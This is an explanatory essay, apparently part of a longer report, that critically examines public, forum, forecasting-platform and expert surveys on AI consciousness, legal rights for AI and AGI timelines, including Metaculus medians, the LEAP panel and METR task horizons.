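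"Some degree" includes very weak beliefs. Respondents rated ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"), and anyone who chose 2 or more counted towards the majority. When Colombatto and colleagues used the same scale in 2024, 57 percent chose 2 or more, but the median was 6. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* presented the 2023 result as a belief held by most users, and Colombatto said that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". A median of 6 out of 100 hardly supports that, and neither does the late-2024 AIMS wave, in which 17 percent said sentient AI already existed.

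In the 2024 study, the link with use also differed by type of AI. Colombatto and colleagues asked separately about digital assistants such as Siri, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and "social AI", meaning companion apps such as Replika. People who used companion apps more often rated ChatGPT as more conscious, but those who used general chatbots more often did not rate it significantly higher. Each step up an eight-point scale of companion app use went with a rating 4.5 points higher, so the model implies a gap of about 32 points between people who had never used one and people who used one several times a day. At least half the sample had never used a companion app, so the estimate depends on a minority of participants.

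Companion apps may persuade people that software has a mind, but people who already sense minds in software may also be the ones who download the apps. Colombatto and colleagues cite stronger evidence of an effect. In a 2023 study by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, people attributed greater mental capacities to ChatGPT after seeing as few as three of its answers. The size of the effect depended on how prone a person was to anthropomorphism.

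Colombatto and colleagues' study also included a small experiment. Participants rated ChatGPT and played a 40-round quiz, in random order. The advice they received during the quiz was presented as ChatGPT's but came from earlier human participants. Those who played first gave an average consciousness rating of 24.2, compared with 18.7 for those who rated first. The difference was barely significant in a conventional test (p = 0.045), and a Bayesian test did not support it.

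As chatbots spread, the average consciousness rating fell from 25.6 in 2023 to 21.5 in 2024, and the share who chose the lowest rating rose from 33 to 43 percent. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the samples differed. The AIMS figures barely moved between 2021 and 2024. If ordinary use strongly increased belief, belief should have risen over this period. The data so far therefore give little support to forecasts that mass use alone will convince the public by 2029, though these surveys don't cover the more capable systems released since.

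### LaMDA, company statements and fiction

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. He pointed to its apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. According to Shevlin, he also tried to find it a lawyer. Google and scientists rejected Lemoine's claim, and he lost his job.

The subject was already in the news. In February Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, answered "Nope", and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan replied that a large field of wheat might equally be "slightly pasta".

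A story like Lemoine's is easy to remember, so it may strongly influence people's guesses about dates. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares AIMS waves from about seven months before his claim and about eleven months after it, and reports significant increases in mind perception and moral concern for AI. But ChatGPT came out between the waves, and in March 2023 leading academics and executives published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. The comparison can't separate the effects of these events or show that any of them caused the increases. To isolate the effect of the LaMDA story on predicted dates, researchers would have to show it to a random half of their respondents and then ask everyone for a date.

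Conflicting statements by AI companies may also influence the public. Dreksler and colleagues note that Anthropic has begun assessing possible welfare concerns about its AI systems, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous". People may conclude that sentient AI is close if they have heard only of Anthropic's work, or the opposite if they have heard only Suleyman. Any estimate of how much these statements change the dates people expect would be a guess.

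The influence of fiction is also a supposition. Anthis and colleagues call sentience one of the mental faculties that science fiction most often gives to future AI, so many people will have seen a sentient machine in a film before they used a chatbot. Even if science fiction fans turned out to expect sentient AI earlier than other people, the films might not be the cause, because people who already expect thinking machines may enjoy films about them.

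A forecaster can guard against vivid stories by counting the evidence behind them. For example, a hundred articles about one engineer's opinion of a single program, LaMDA, count as one piece of evidence.

### Precedents for nonhuman rights

Supporters of machine rights often point out that companies, and even a river, are already legal persons. An experiment by Lima and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues describe, suggests that this kind of argument persuades people. Lima's team presented eleven possible AI rights to 1,270 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 164 recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. Participants tended to oppose all of the rights, including freedom of speech and the right to enter contracts, except protection from cruel treatment.

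The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of four interventions meant to correct common misconceptions about AI rights. The interventions significantly increased support, and the most effective one gave examples of nonhumans that already had rights and duties. Anthis and colleagues explain that the examples presented AI rights as a realistic possibility.

Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of causation than the AIMS waves are for LaMDA's effect. But like the AIMS question on legal rights, the experiment measures support, not expectation. Learning that a river is a legal person may reasonably raise someone's estimate of whether a computer could become one, but it is little evidence of how soon. A list of successful precedents also omits the claims that courts and parliaments rejected, so it makes legal rights look easier to obtain than they are.

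### Machines that seem to feel, people who believe it, and a law that responds

Predictions about machine rights often merge three steps: machines come to seem as if they feel, people believe that they do, and the law responds. LaMDA seemed to Lemoine to have feelings, he believed that it did, and he sought legal help for it, but he was dismissed and LaMDA gained no new rights. *AI models as consciousness attributors* similarly distinguishes whether a system is conscious from whether people ascribe consciousness to it. Either can be true without the other, because the cues that persuade people may have nothing to do with what produces experience.

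The evidence is strongest for the first step. Shevlin cites a 2025 Collective Intelligence Project survey of people in more than seventy countries, over a third of whom said they had felt that an AI system truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. These answers may reflect only a passing impression.

Belief requires more, and Shevlin distinguishes ironic from unironic anthropomorphism. A driver who calls his car sulky doesn't mean it, and many users treat a companion app as interactive fiction. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, some users called their companions "lobotomized" and mourned them. Their grief shows attachment but not necessarily belief, since people also grieve for characters in novels. Lemoine, who risked his job, plainly meant what he said. The test of whether a forecaster has evidence of belief is whether the people he cites would act on it at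 some cost to themselves.

Even sincere belief that an AI system has subjective experience might not change the law. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents how such a system should be treated if they were confident it had subjective experience. Only 48 percent of the public agreed that the law should protect it from harm and mistreatment, and 36 percent that it should have some civil and political rights. Among the researchers surveyed, the figures were 57 and 29 percent. In a separate question, 43 percent of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake, compared with 91 percent for animals. Animals remain property despite that concern, so weaker concern for AI is a poor basis for predicting full legal rights within a few years.

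Separating the steps also exposes an arithmetic error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that machines will seem to feel by 2029, a 40 percent chance that most people will then believe it, and a 10 percent chance that some legislature will then act on the belief. The chance of all three is 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.10, or 3.6 percent. Someone who merges the steps may report a number close to 90 percent, because anyone with a phone can observe whether machines seem to feel. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a legislature grants legal personality for convenience.

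### The case for taking behaviour seriously

Dismissing everyone who sees a mind in a chatbot as mistaken would be unfair. Shevlin imagines humans befriending aliens, and some falling in love with them, before scientists discover that the aliens' brains lack what the best theories say consciousness requires. Many people would doubt the theories before they doubted that their friends were conscious. He admits that chatbots differ from the aliens because they have no biology and get their human-like behaviour from humans.

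His main point is that experts have no agreed test to offer instead. Researchers keep proposing theories of consciousness and nobody refutes them, and more than 150 people signed a letter dismissing one leading theory as pseudoscience. Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious, and no experiment could settle whether they are right. Experts also rely on intuition. In John Searle's thought experiment, a man in a room who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules, and readers are supposed to find it obvious that nothing in the room understands the language. People who grow up with AI tutors and companions may have different intuitions.

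Philosophers disagree about how far everyday talk of minds applies to chatbots. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call those who think at least some of this talk is warranted "inflationists" and those who think all of it is misplaced "deflationists". *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out an argument for inflationism. People can predict ChatGPT's answers by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals, and the success of those predictions gives some reason to think it has them. The argument is weaker for feelings, because a system could pursue a goal without enjoying anything.

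Shevlin also sets out serious objections to relying on behaviour. Whether a lobster suffers in boiling water seems to be a fact about the lobster, however people describe it. People sometimes see minds where there are none, as when they briefly mistake a windblown paper bag for an animal. Developers train chatbots on human writing, so a chatbot could produce a convincing account of pain simply because people have written many.

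A moderate position would treat behaviour as evidence of machine consciousness, but not as conclusive evidence. Shevlin sees room for a similar compromise, in which public attitudes help to determine whether AI systems are conscious but don't have the final say. If he is right, widespread belief that machines feel would be part of the case that they do, and sceptics could not dismiss it as a popular error.

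## Reading forum polls and forecasting platforms

Someone who writes online that "most people expect AGI by 2030" may have taken the date from an open thread, a forum poll or a forecasting platform. All three rely on volunteers, but they differ in how precisely people must answer and whether anyone checks the answers later.

| | Open thread | Forum poll | Forecasting platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Members who feel like writing | Members who see the poll and click | Registered forecasters, many of them keen on AI |
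| What they answer | Whatever the opening post asks, in their own words | A fixed question, often loosely defined | A question with resolution criteria |
| How the answers become one figure | Usually they don't | A median or a count, with equal votes | A weighted average or a market price |
| Scoring | Only if somebody goes back to check | Rare | Routine, once the outcome is known |

### Predictions in open threads

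Some threads borrow rules from forecasting. In *2026 prediction thread* (2025), a member of the discussion forum The Motte listed events that might happen by the end of 2026 and invited others to say how confident they were in each. The member hid the first set of answers behind spoiler tags, which makes others less likely to copy them, and asked anyone who disputed a prediction to give their own odds. One item was that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, would declare that AGI or superintelligence had arrived. It is easy to check whether he made such a declaration, but that wouldn't establish whether the declaration was true. In a looser yearly thread on Reddit's r/singularity, members predict the years of AGI, superintelligence and the singularity, the point after which progress becomes too fast to predict.

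Few people go back to old predictions and count the misses. Taylor does this every year for a selection of public statements. Of the twelve about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions*, she judged one correct and one partly correct. Nine predicted more than happened, including a claim that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The last, which Taylor made herself in 2023, predicted too little. She warns that people who make notable short-range predictions tend to be those who expect impressive AI, so her tally doesn't represent everyone who thought about 2025. She also marked as false a forecast made with only 60 percent confidence, although such forecasts should fail four times in ten.

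People who write down their forecasts also predict AI advances too late. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions that its author made in mid-January. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious. AI then proved a series of theorems, which cast doubt on the prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year.

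Forum threads are often more useful for the reasons people give than for the dates they predict. On one general-interest message board, a member asked which society would be the first to recognize AI systems as persons, and suggested an oil state, a small island nation and a colony on Mars, among others. The wording implied that some society would do so, but the replies were divided.

Those who thought the law might act early gave reasons that did not depend on AGI. One expected people to fight for their chatbot companions by arguing that ending the service would be murder, and thought this argument would succeed somewhere. Others pointed to financial motives, saying that an AI system's owner might want it to be a legal person to keep a data centre running or to conceal who controls it.

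The sceptics answered that any AI system will start out as somebody's property, and raised the problem of copies. One accepted legal personality for a river but saw no such need for AI. Another thought recognition would have to wait until science could explain subjective experience.

Nobody in the exchange gave a year or a probability, so forecasters can't score it, but it does help them decide what to watch. If users' attachment to AI or companies' pursuit of profit can lead to a law giving computers rights, the growth of companion apps and lobbying by AI companies matter more than the median forecast date for AGI.

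### Two forums answer the same question

In late 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, ran *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*. One question was by what year AI would "be able to do intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". It matched a question in a 2023 survey of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The survey's organizer published the findings in *2023 Survey Results* (2024).

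| | LessWrong | Effective Altruism Forum |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | Around the end of 2023 | Late 2025 |
| Answers to the AGI question | 425 | Probably a few dozen |
| Median year for AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Median year for the singularity | 2040 | 2038.5 |

The figure of "a few dozen" voters is a guess based on a companion poll on slowing down AI, which drew 39 votes. If turnout was similar, the roughly 15 percent who expected AGI by 2030 were about six people.

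The five-year gap between the AGI medians is hard to interpret. LessWrong respondents were looking about seven years ahead and Effective Altruism Forum voters about ten, but the surveys were two years apart, and AI progressed in between. The questions also differed, as Effective Altruism Forum voters gave the year with an even chance of AGI before or after it, while LessWrong respondents simply gave the year they thought it would arrive. The answer format made a small difference, because Effective Altruism Forum voters had to choose from 21 positions that jumped from 2032 to 2035. The poll's author estimates that the median would have been about 2034 on a continuous scale.

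The shared wording also leaves unclear whether AI must manage all the intellectual tasks of experts or only some. On LessWrong, 31 people gave 2023 or an earlier year, and the organizer conceded that they had a point. Removing their answers left the median at 2030.

Medians are much safer to quote from such polls than averages. The 397 LessWrong answers about the singularity averaged 2051. When the organizer removed six answers that gave years already past, the average rose to 2071, but the median stayed at 2040.

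Both forums predicted later dates than the US public did. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, the public's median estimate was that "AGI", which the survey did not define, was two years away.

Comments under a poll can reveal doubts that the votes don't show. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI by 2035 at far below 1 in 10,000 but could not name a median year. The poll's chart would show such a person as one late vote or no vote, but the commenter had drawn two years from a random number generator, 2158 and 2083, and asked what method would do better.

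### When people with short timelines vote more often

The person who posted the Effective Altruism Forum poll suspected that members who worked on AI were more likely to vote and that they expected AGI sooner. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and those who expect AGI in 2029 are three times as likely to vote as everyone else. This self-selection would make their view look more common in the poll than it is among the members.

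| Year the member expects AGI | Members | Share who vote | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| 2035 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 2050 | 400 | 10% | 40 |

The median member expects AGI in 2035, but the median of the 160 votes is 2029. Only 30 percent of members expect it by then, compared with 56 percent of voters. A forum a hundred times larger would produce the same wrong median, even with more votes.

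If members with short timelines are three times as likely to vote as other members, and their share of the voters is *v*, then their share of the membership is *v* / (3 − 2*v*). In the Effective Altruism Forum poll, 15 percent of voters expected AGI by 2030, so the share of members who expected it would be 0.15 / 2.7, or about 6 percent. The factor of three is invented, and the real one can't be calculated from the votes alone. Estimating it would require surveying a random sample of members, including those who ignored the poll.

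Recruitment affects who takes part in a poll. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) is open to anyone who follows the link, and by tradition other members upvote people who comment that they have taken it. Regular users have more reason to care about upvotes than occasional readers. Self-selection can also make a poll's predicted date too late, for example if a thread about an AI bubble attracts mostly sceptics.

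AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for a similar effect in public statements. It compared several surveys with public predictions by similar groups in a dataset from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. Median dates for human-level AI were roughly a decade later in the surveys than in the public statements. One likely reason is that people volunteer predictions they think are surprising or interesting, while survey respondents also give dull ones. AI Impacts concludes that this bias probably makes the median public statement less than a decade too early.

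The gap between surveys and public statements doesn't justify adding ten years to every date in a blog post. AI Impacts calls the comparison "rough and non-rigorous", made no effort to control for most variables, and found gaps ranging from nothing to two decades. A gap found among older predictions may also not apply now that many people expect AGI within five years. And surveys could give later dates than public statements without being more accurate.

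### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus, the best-known source of AGI dates from a platform, also relies on volunteers, but it makes them answer a much more exact question. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when somebody would devise, test and publicly announce a single software system that could do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
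- score at least 90 percent on a test of common sense that turns on ambiguous words
- do as well in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as a student at the 75th percentile
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen within 100 hours of play

The tests don't require a system to have feelings or be able to hold a job. A system that could pass every test doesn't count until someone has tested it, so the forecast date includes any delay before testing.

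Metaculus has a stricter question about the first "general AI system", without "weakly". To qualify, a system must show skill with a robot and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send images and audio as well as text. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a career advice charity, finds this definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so a program might do most remote office work and still fail. Another might pass but be unable to do most of that work, because the definition leaves out long projects and original scientific insight.

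Each forecaster on a date question spreads probability over the possible dates. Metaculus keeps the latest forecast from each person, gives newer ones more weight, and averages them into a single curve. The published median is the date by which that curve reaches 50 percent, which may differ from the middle forecaster's own estimate. Under the weighting formula, moving the result substantially takes updates from roughly the square root of the total number of forecasters, or about 42 people out of 1,800. A date attributed to 1,800 forecasters may therefore largely reflect a much smaller group that has updated recently.

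The quartiles are more useful than the median for judging a claim about 2029. On 20 June 2026, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028, and its upper quartile, the date by which the forecast gave a 75 percent chance, was in March 2032. The end of 2029 is about 41 percent of the way between them. If the probability rises evenly over that period, the chance by then is 50 + 0.41 × 25, or about 60 percent. For the stricter question, the lower quartile was 20 March 2029 and the median was February 2033, so the same method gives about 30 percent, half the probability under the weaker definition.

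On Manifold, people trade on outcomes with play money. Its market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria of the stricter Metaculus question and has shown an expected date in 2036. An expected date is an average, so a modest chance of a very late arrival can push it well past the median. The 2036 date may therefore reflect much the same opinion as the Metaculus date.

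### Why the median keeps moving

The median for weakly general AI moved closer during the first half of 2025 and has since receded.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 32 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 |
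| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 |

Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was October 2027 in February 2025, and May 2027 by July. The expected wait shrank by eleven months while only five months passed, so opinion had shifted towards an earlier date. From the end of August 2025 to late July 2026, the forecast date moved sixteen months later while eleven months passed, so weakly general AI was further off at the end of that period than at the start.

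Most of this delay could come from the passage of time rather than from forecasters losing confidence in AI progress. At the end of August 2025, the Metaculus curve put a quarter of the probability before 9 January 2026, half before 19 April 2027 and three quarters before 5 June 2030. January passed and the question remained open. If forecasters learned only that, they would remove the first quarter and split the remaining 75 percentage points in half, putting the new median at 25 + 37.5 = 62.5 percent on the old curve. That is halfway between the old median and the upper quartile, which on a straight line is November 2028. The actual median in July 2026 was slightly earlier, at August 2028.

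The straight line is an approximation. The real curve is probably steeper near the start, and some forecasters may have left probability on dates that had already passed. Still, the size of the delay is no reason to think forecasters became more pessimistic.

It also doesn't prove the earlier forecast wrong. April 2027 is still ahead, and the August 2025 curve gave a 50 percent chance that weakly general AI would arrive later than that. An event with a 25 percent chance of happening by January 2026 should fail to happen by then three times out of four. Someone would have to check many such forecasts to find out whether they are biased.

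Over a longer period the dates have mostly moved closer. The median for the stricter question was 50 years away in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours, and was 2033 in February 2026, even though it had moved two years later over the previous twelve months. Small moves deserve little attention. Between 20 June and 26 July 2026, the date for weakly general AI moved two months later, while the stricter one moved four months earlier, to October 2032. A reader who finds a Metaculus date in an article should check when the writer copied it and what the current forecast is.

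### Records, scores and accuracy on AI

Supporters of platforms can reply that self-selection matters less when people's mistakes stay on record. Metaculus keeps every forecast, scores it when the question resolves, and lets others see who has done well, whereas someone who posts a reckless date in a thread can forget about it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the combined forecasts on Metaculus have proved effective for near-term political and economic events. But Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI, and skill at short-range questions may not carry over to a radically new technology.

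Scoring also gives forecasters little reason to be careful with AGI questions in particular. The question about weakly general AI closes in 2200 unless it resolves sooner, and no one has received a score on it yet. A forecaster can therefore have a good reputation for predicting elections while their AGI date remains untested.

The available scores on AI questions do not favour either side of the timelines debate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The group with longer timelines predicted events in 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy over a single year can't show whose AGI date to trust, because two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the tests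 measure little that matters.

AI programs now enter forecasting tournaments too. They held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup when *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) appeared. The paper, whose author works with a company that builds such programs, compares the results to an exhibition match rather than a strict contest with human forecasters. The Cup's questions, such as those on an Ethiopian election and the Pope's travels, also resolve quickly, so success there is weak evidence of skill at predicting AGI dates, as is a human forecaster's record on elections.

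The most useful platform question about legal rights for computers would specify a law and a deadline. It would resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn from the result, and they would not have to guess how long a parliament takes to respond to AGI.

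## Comparing lay forecasts with those of experts

Lay and expert forecasts can differ by decades just because the questions differ. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the US public's median date for sentient AI was 2028. That question was about feelings, and the median left out everyone who answered "never". The median expert on a 2026 panel gave 2050 for AGI, but that question was about professional skill and assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100. The 22-year gap therefore doesn't show that the public expects thinking machines sooner than experts do.

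In a fair comparison, both groups answer the same question at about the same time, with the same definition and answer options. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to compare academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The samples also matter, because if the "public" consists of people who enjoy forecasting, the study compares experts with hobbyists.

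### Two older surveys in which the public expected machines sooner

The belief that laypeople expect advanced AI much earlier than experts do goes back to surveys from before ChatGPT. In one, published in 2018, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI experts and readers of a news article about AI to name the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2061 among the experts and 2039 among the readers. The readers had chosen to read about AI and then to answer, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

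*High-level machine intelligence* reports a larger survey from the same year. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy, asked 2,000 US adults how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

| By | Median probability | With a computer science or engineering degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 54% | 50% |
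| 2038 | 70% | 70% |
| 2068 | 88% | 73% |

To turn these answers into a date, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2026. Katja Grace and colleagues had combined AI researchers' forecasts from a 2016 survey in the same way and got 2061, which is 35 years later.

That gap is probably too large to be an artefact, but the two surveys used different milestones. Grace's team had asked about machines better than all humans at all tasks, a much higher bar than machines better than the median human at almost all tasks. GovAI doubted that the definitions explained the difference and cited a 2017 pilot survey, which it described as using Grace's definition. The median respondent in the pilot gave a 44 percent probability by 2027. However, the definition GovAI quotes from the pilot refers to "the intelligence of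 an average human being", so the pilot doesn't show what the public would have said about the stricter milestone.

The degree column is a partial check, because everyone in it answered the same questions. People with technical degrees were slightly more cautious about 2028 and noticeably more cautious about 2068. But there were only 195 of them, and someone with an engineering degree isn't necessarily an AI researcher.

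### Subjective experience: a shared date of 2050

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues gave AI researchers and US adults the same questions and the same definition of subjective experience, which makes their survey a much cleaner comparison. The researchers had all published at leading conferences.

Each respondent estimated either the probability that AI with subjective experience would exist by a given year (the fixed-date format) or the year by which that probability would reach a given level (the fixed-probability format).

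| Question | AI researchers (median) | Public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it already exists (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which it is 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which it is 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which it is 90% likely | 2100 | 2075 |

The public put more probability than researchers on the near future and less on the end of the century, but the differences were small. Answers varied far more within each group than between them. The standard deviation of the answers for 2034 was about 32 percentage points in both groups, so two researchers picked at random would usually disagree by more than the two groups did.

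The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI will never have subjective experience, while the median member of the public gave 25 percent. Laypeople were more sceptical in this respect, but they also gave a higher chance that AI with subjective experience already exists.

Neither group was very confident in its forecasts. On a scale from 0 to 100, median confidence was 51 among researchers and 52 among laypeople. Publishing AI research apparently doesn't make people more confident about when AI will have subjective experience. Both groups also gave a median chance of only 60 percent that people would be able to tell if an AI system had it.

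### Why the two formats disagree

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the third. The public gave a 60 percent chance of AI with subjective experience by 2100, but when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90 percent, they answered 2075. Researchers' answers conflict less, with a 70 percent chance by 2100 in the first format and 90 percent by the same year in the second.

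One cause is that people could not choose "never" in the fixed-probability format, which Dreksler and colleagues warn may have made the dates too early. For example, an invented respondent, Lena, thinks there is a 25 percent chance that no AI will ever feel anything, so her probability that one eventually will can't exceed 75 percent. If asked for the chance by 2100, she can honestly answer 60 percent. If asked for the year when the chance reaches 90 percent, she has to enter a year even though none fits her view, and she might choose 2075 because it seems distant enough.

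The date or probability given in a question may also affect the answer. People asked how likely an event is by 2034 may doubt that ten years is enough. If they are asked instead when the event becomes 10 percent likely, they may choose an early year because 10 percent sounds small.

The answers conflict mainly over the later dates. A straight line between the researchers' fixed-date answers for 2034 and 2100 reaches 50 percent around 2071, and the public's reaches it around 2078, both well after 2050. But a straight line only crudely approximates what people believe, since many probably expect most of the chance to fall in the earlier decades. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the median forecast did not differ significantly between the formats or between the groups.

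Extremely late years also distort averages in the fixed-probability format, where the mean year the public gave for a 50 percent chance was 2179. When people give probabilities instead, outliers are limited because no answer can exceed 100 percent.

The fixed-date answers are more useful for judging a claim about 2029. If the probability rises evenly from 2024 to 2034, the medians imply about 15 percent by 2030 among researchers and 20 percent among the public. The other question format gives 10 percent for both groups. On either set of figures, it is wrong to say that experts consider machines that can feel imminent or that they rule them out.

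### Specialists in digital minds

AI researchers may know a lot about training models but very little about consciousness. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) looked for people who had thought about both. They surveyed 67 participants in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. A "digital mind" meant a computer system capable of subjective experience, and participants had to consider only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

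| By | Median probability of a digital mind |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The even-odds year is again 2050. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Caviola worked on both surveys and the samples differ. People who study digital minds are more likely than others to think them possible and important. Caviola and Saad say that they probably over-represented this view, and they recommend the larger survey of AI researchers as a complement. Their survey also set a higher threshold. A system with experiences as faint as an insect's would count for Dreksler's respondents but not for theirs. The sample should make the date earlier and the higher threshold should make it later, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

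Eighty-nine percent of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Caviola and Saad caution against reading this as a firm belief about the order of events, because some participants may have been confident that AGI would arrive soon but unsure about digital minds.

The survey also covered rights, which very few expert surveys do. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created no later than 2040, and most of the questions concerned the ten years after its creation. They expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within that decade, but only limited support for full civil rights. They disagreed about whether the rights of digital minds would become a major political issue by then. Most expected a sizable number of the systems to claim subjective experience or ask for legal protection, which is similar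 to what Kurzweil predicted.

The participants' answers are weak evidence for a claim about 2029. They gave only a 20 percent chance that the first digital mind would exist by 2030, and they were describing the decade after it appeared, which would run to 2038 if one appeared in 2028. Their answers also don't rule out an early law passed for convenience.

### A panel on which the public is slower

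The best recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. At its launch it had more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. The public group is weighted to match the US population, but it consists largely of keen participants in earlier studies, who have had more practice at forecasting than most people.

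In the panel's first three waves, the public predicted less AI progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons and more in 21 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which the public again predicted slower progress. Panelists rated the impact AI will have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and Wave 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

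The gap has therefore reversed since 2018, but this doesn't prove that the public has become more cautious. GovAI asked about machines that outperform people at nearly everything, while many LEAP questions concern narrower measures, such as the use of AI at work. Laypeople can expect both a dramatic invention soon and slow adoption. The 2023 AIMS supplement found a median forecast of two years for AGI, so lay timelines could still be very short after ChatGPT's release.

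Wave 8's AGI question shows how much a headline forecast can depend on its condition. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It first asked how likely it is that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert answer was 80 percent. It then asked in what year they would agree, assuming they do so before 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

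"Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 80 percent. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall probability:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |

On these figures, the overall probability passes 50 percent in the late 2050s. The definition is demanding, since a system could surpass most people at most office work and still fail it because it costs too much or falls short in a single profession. A weaker kind of AGI would probably arrive earlier.

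### Eight-hour software tasks and the end-2026 forecasts

Wave 8 also included a question with a more measurable answer, based on the time horizon metric devised by METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems. The public's median forecast was years later than the other groups'.

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI reaches 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
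| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. Skilled people do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time people took, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 or 80 percent.

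The curve is roughly *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the task length at which the chance of success is 50 percent (the 50 percent horizon), and *b* sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 80 percent, (*t*/*h*)^*b* is 1/4, so if *b* is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. People who quote a horizon without its success rate can easily be off by a factor of four or more.

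An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a program can do an employee's full day of work. The horizon is based on how long the tasks take people who are new to them, and an employee who knows the project might finish far sooner. The tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve vague requests and working with other people. METR says that such a horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

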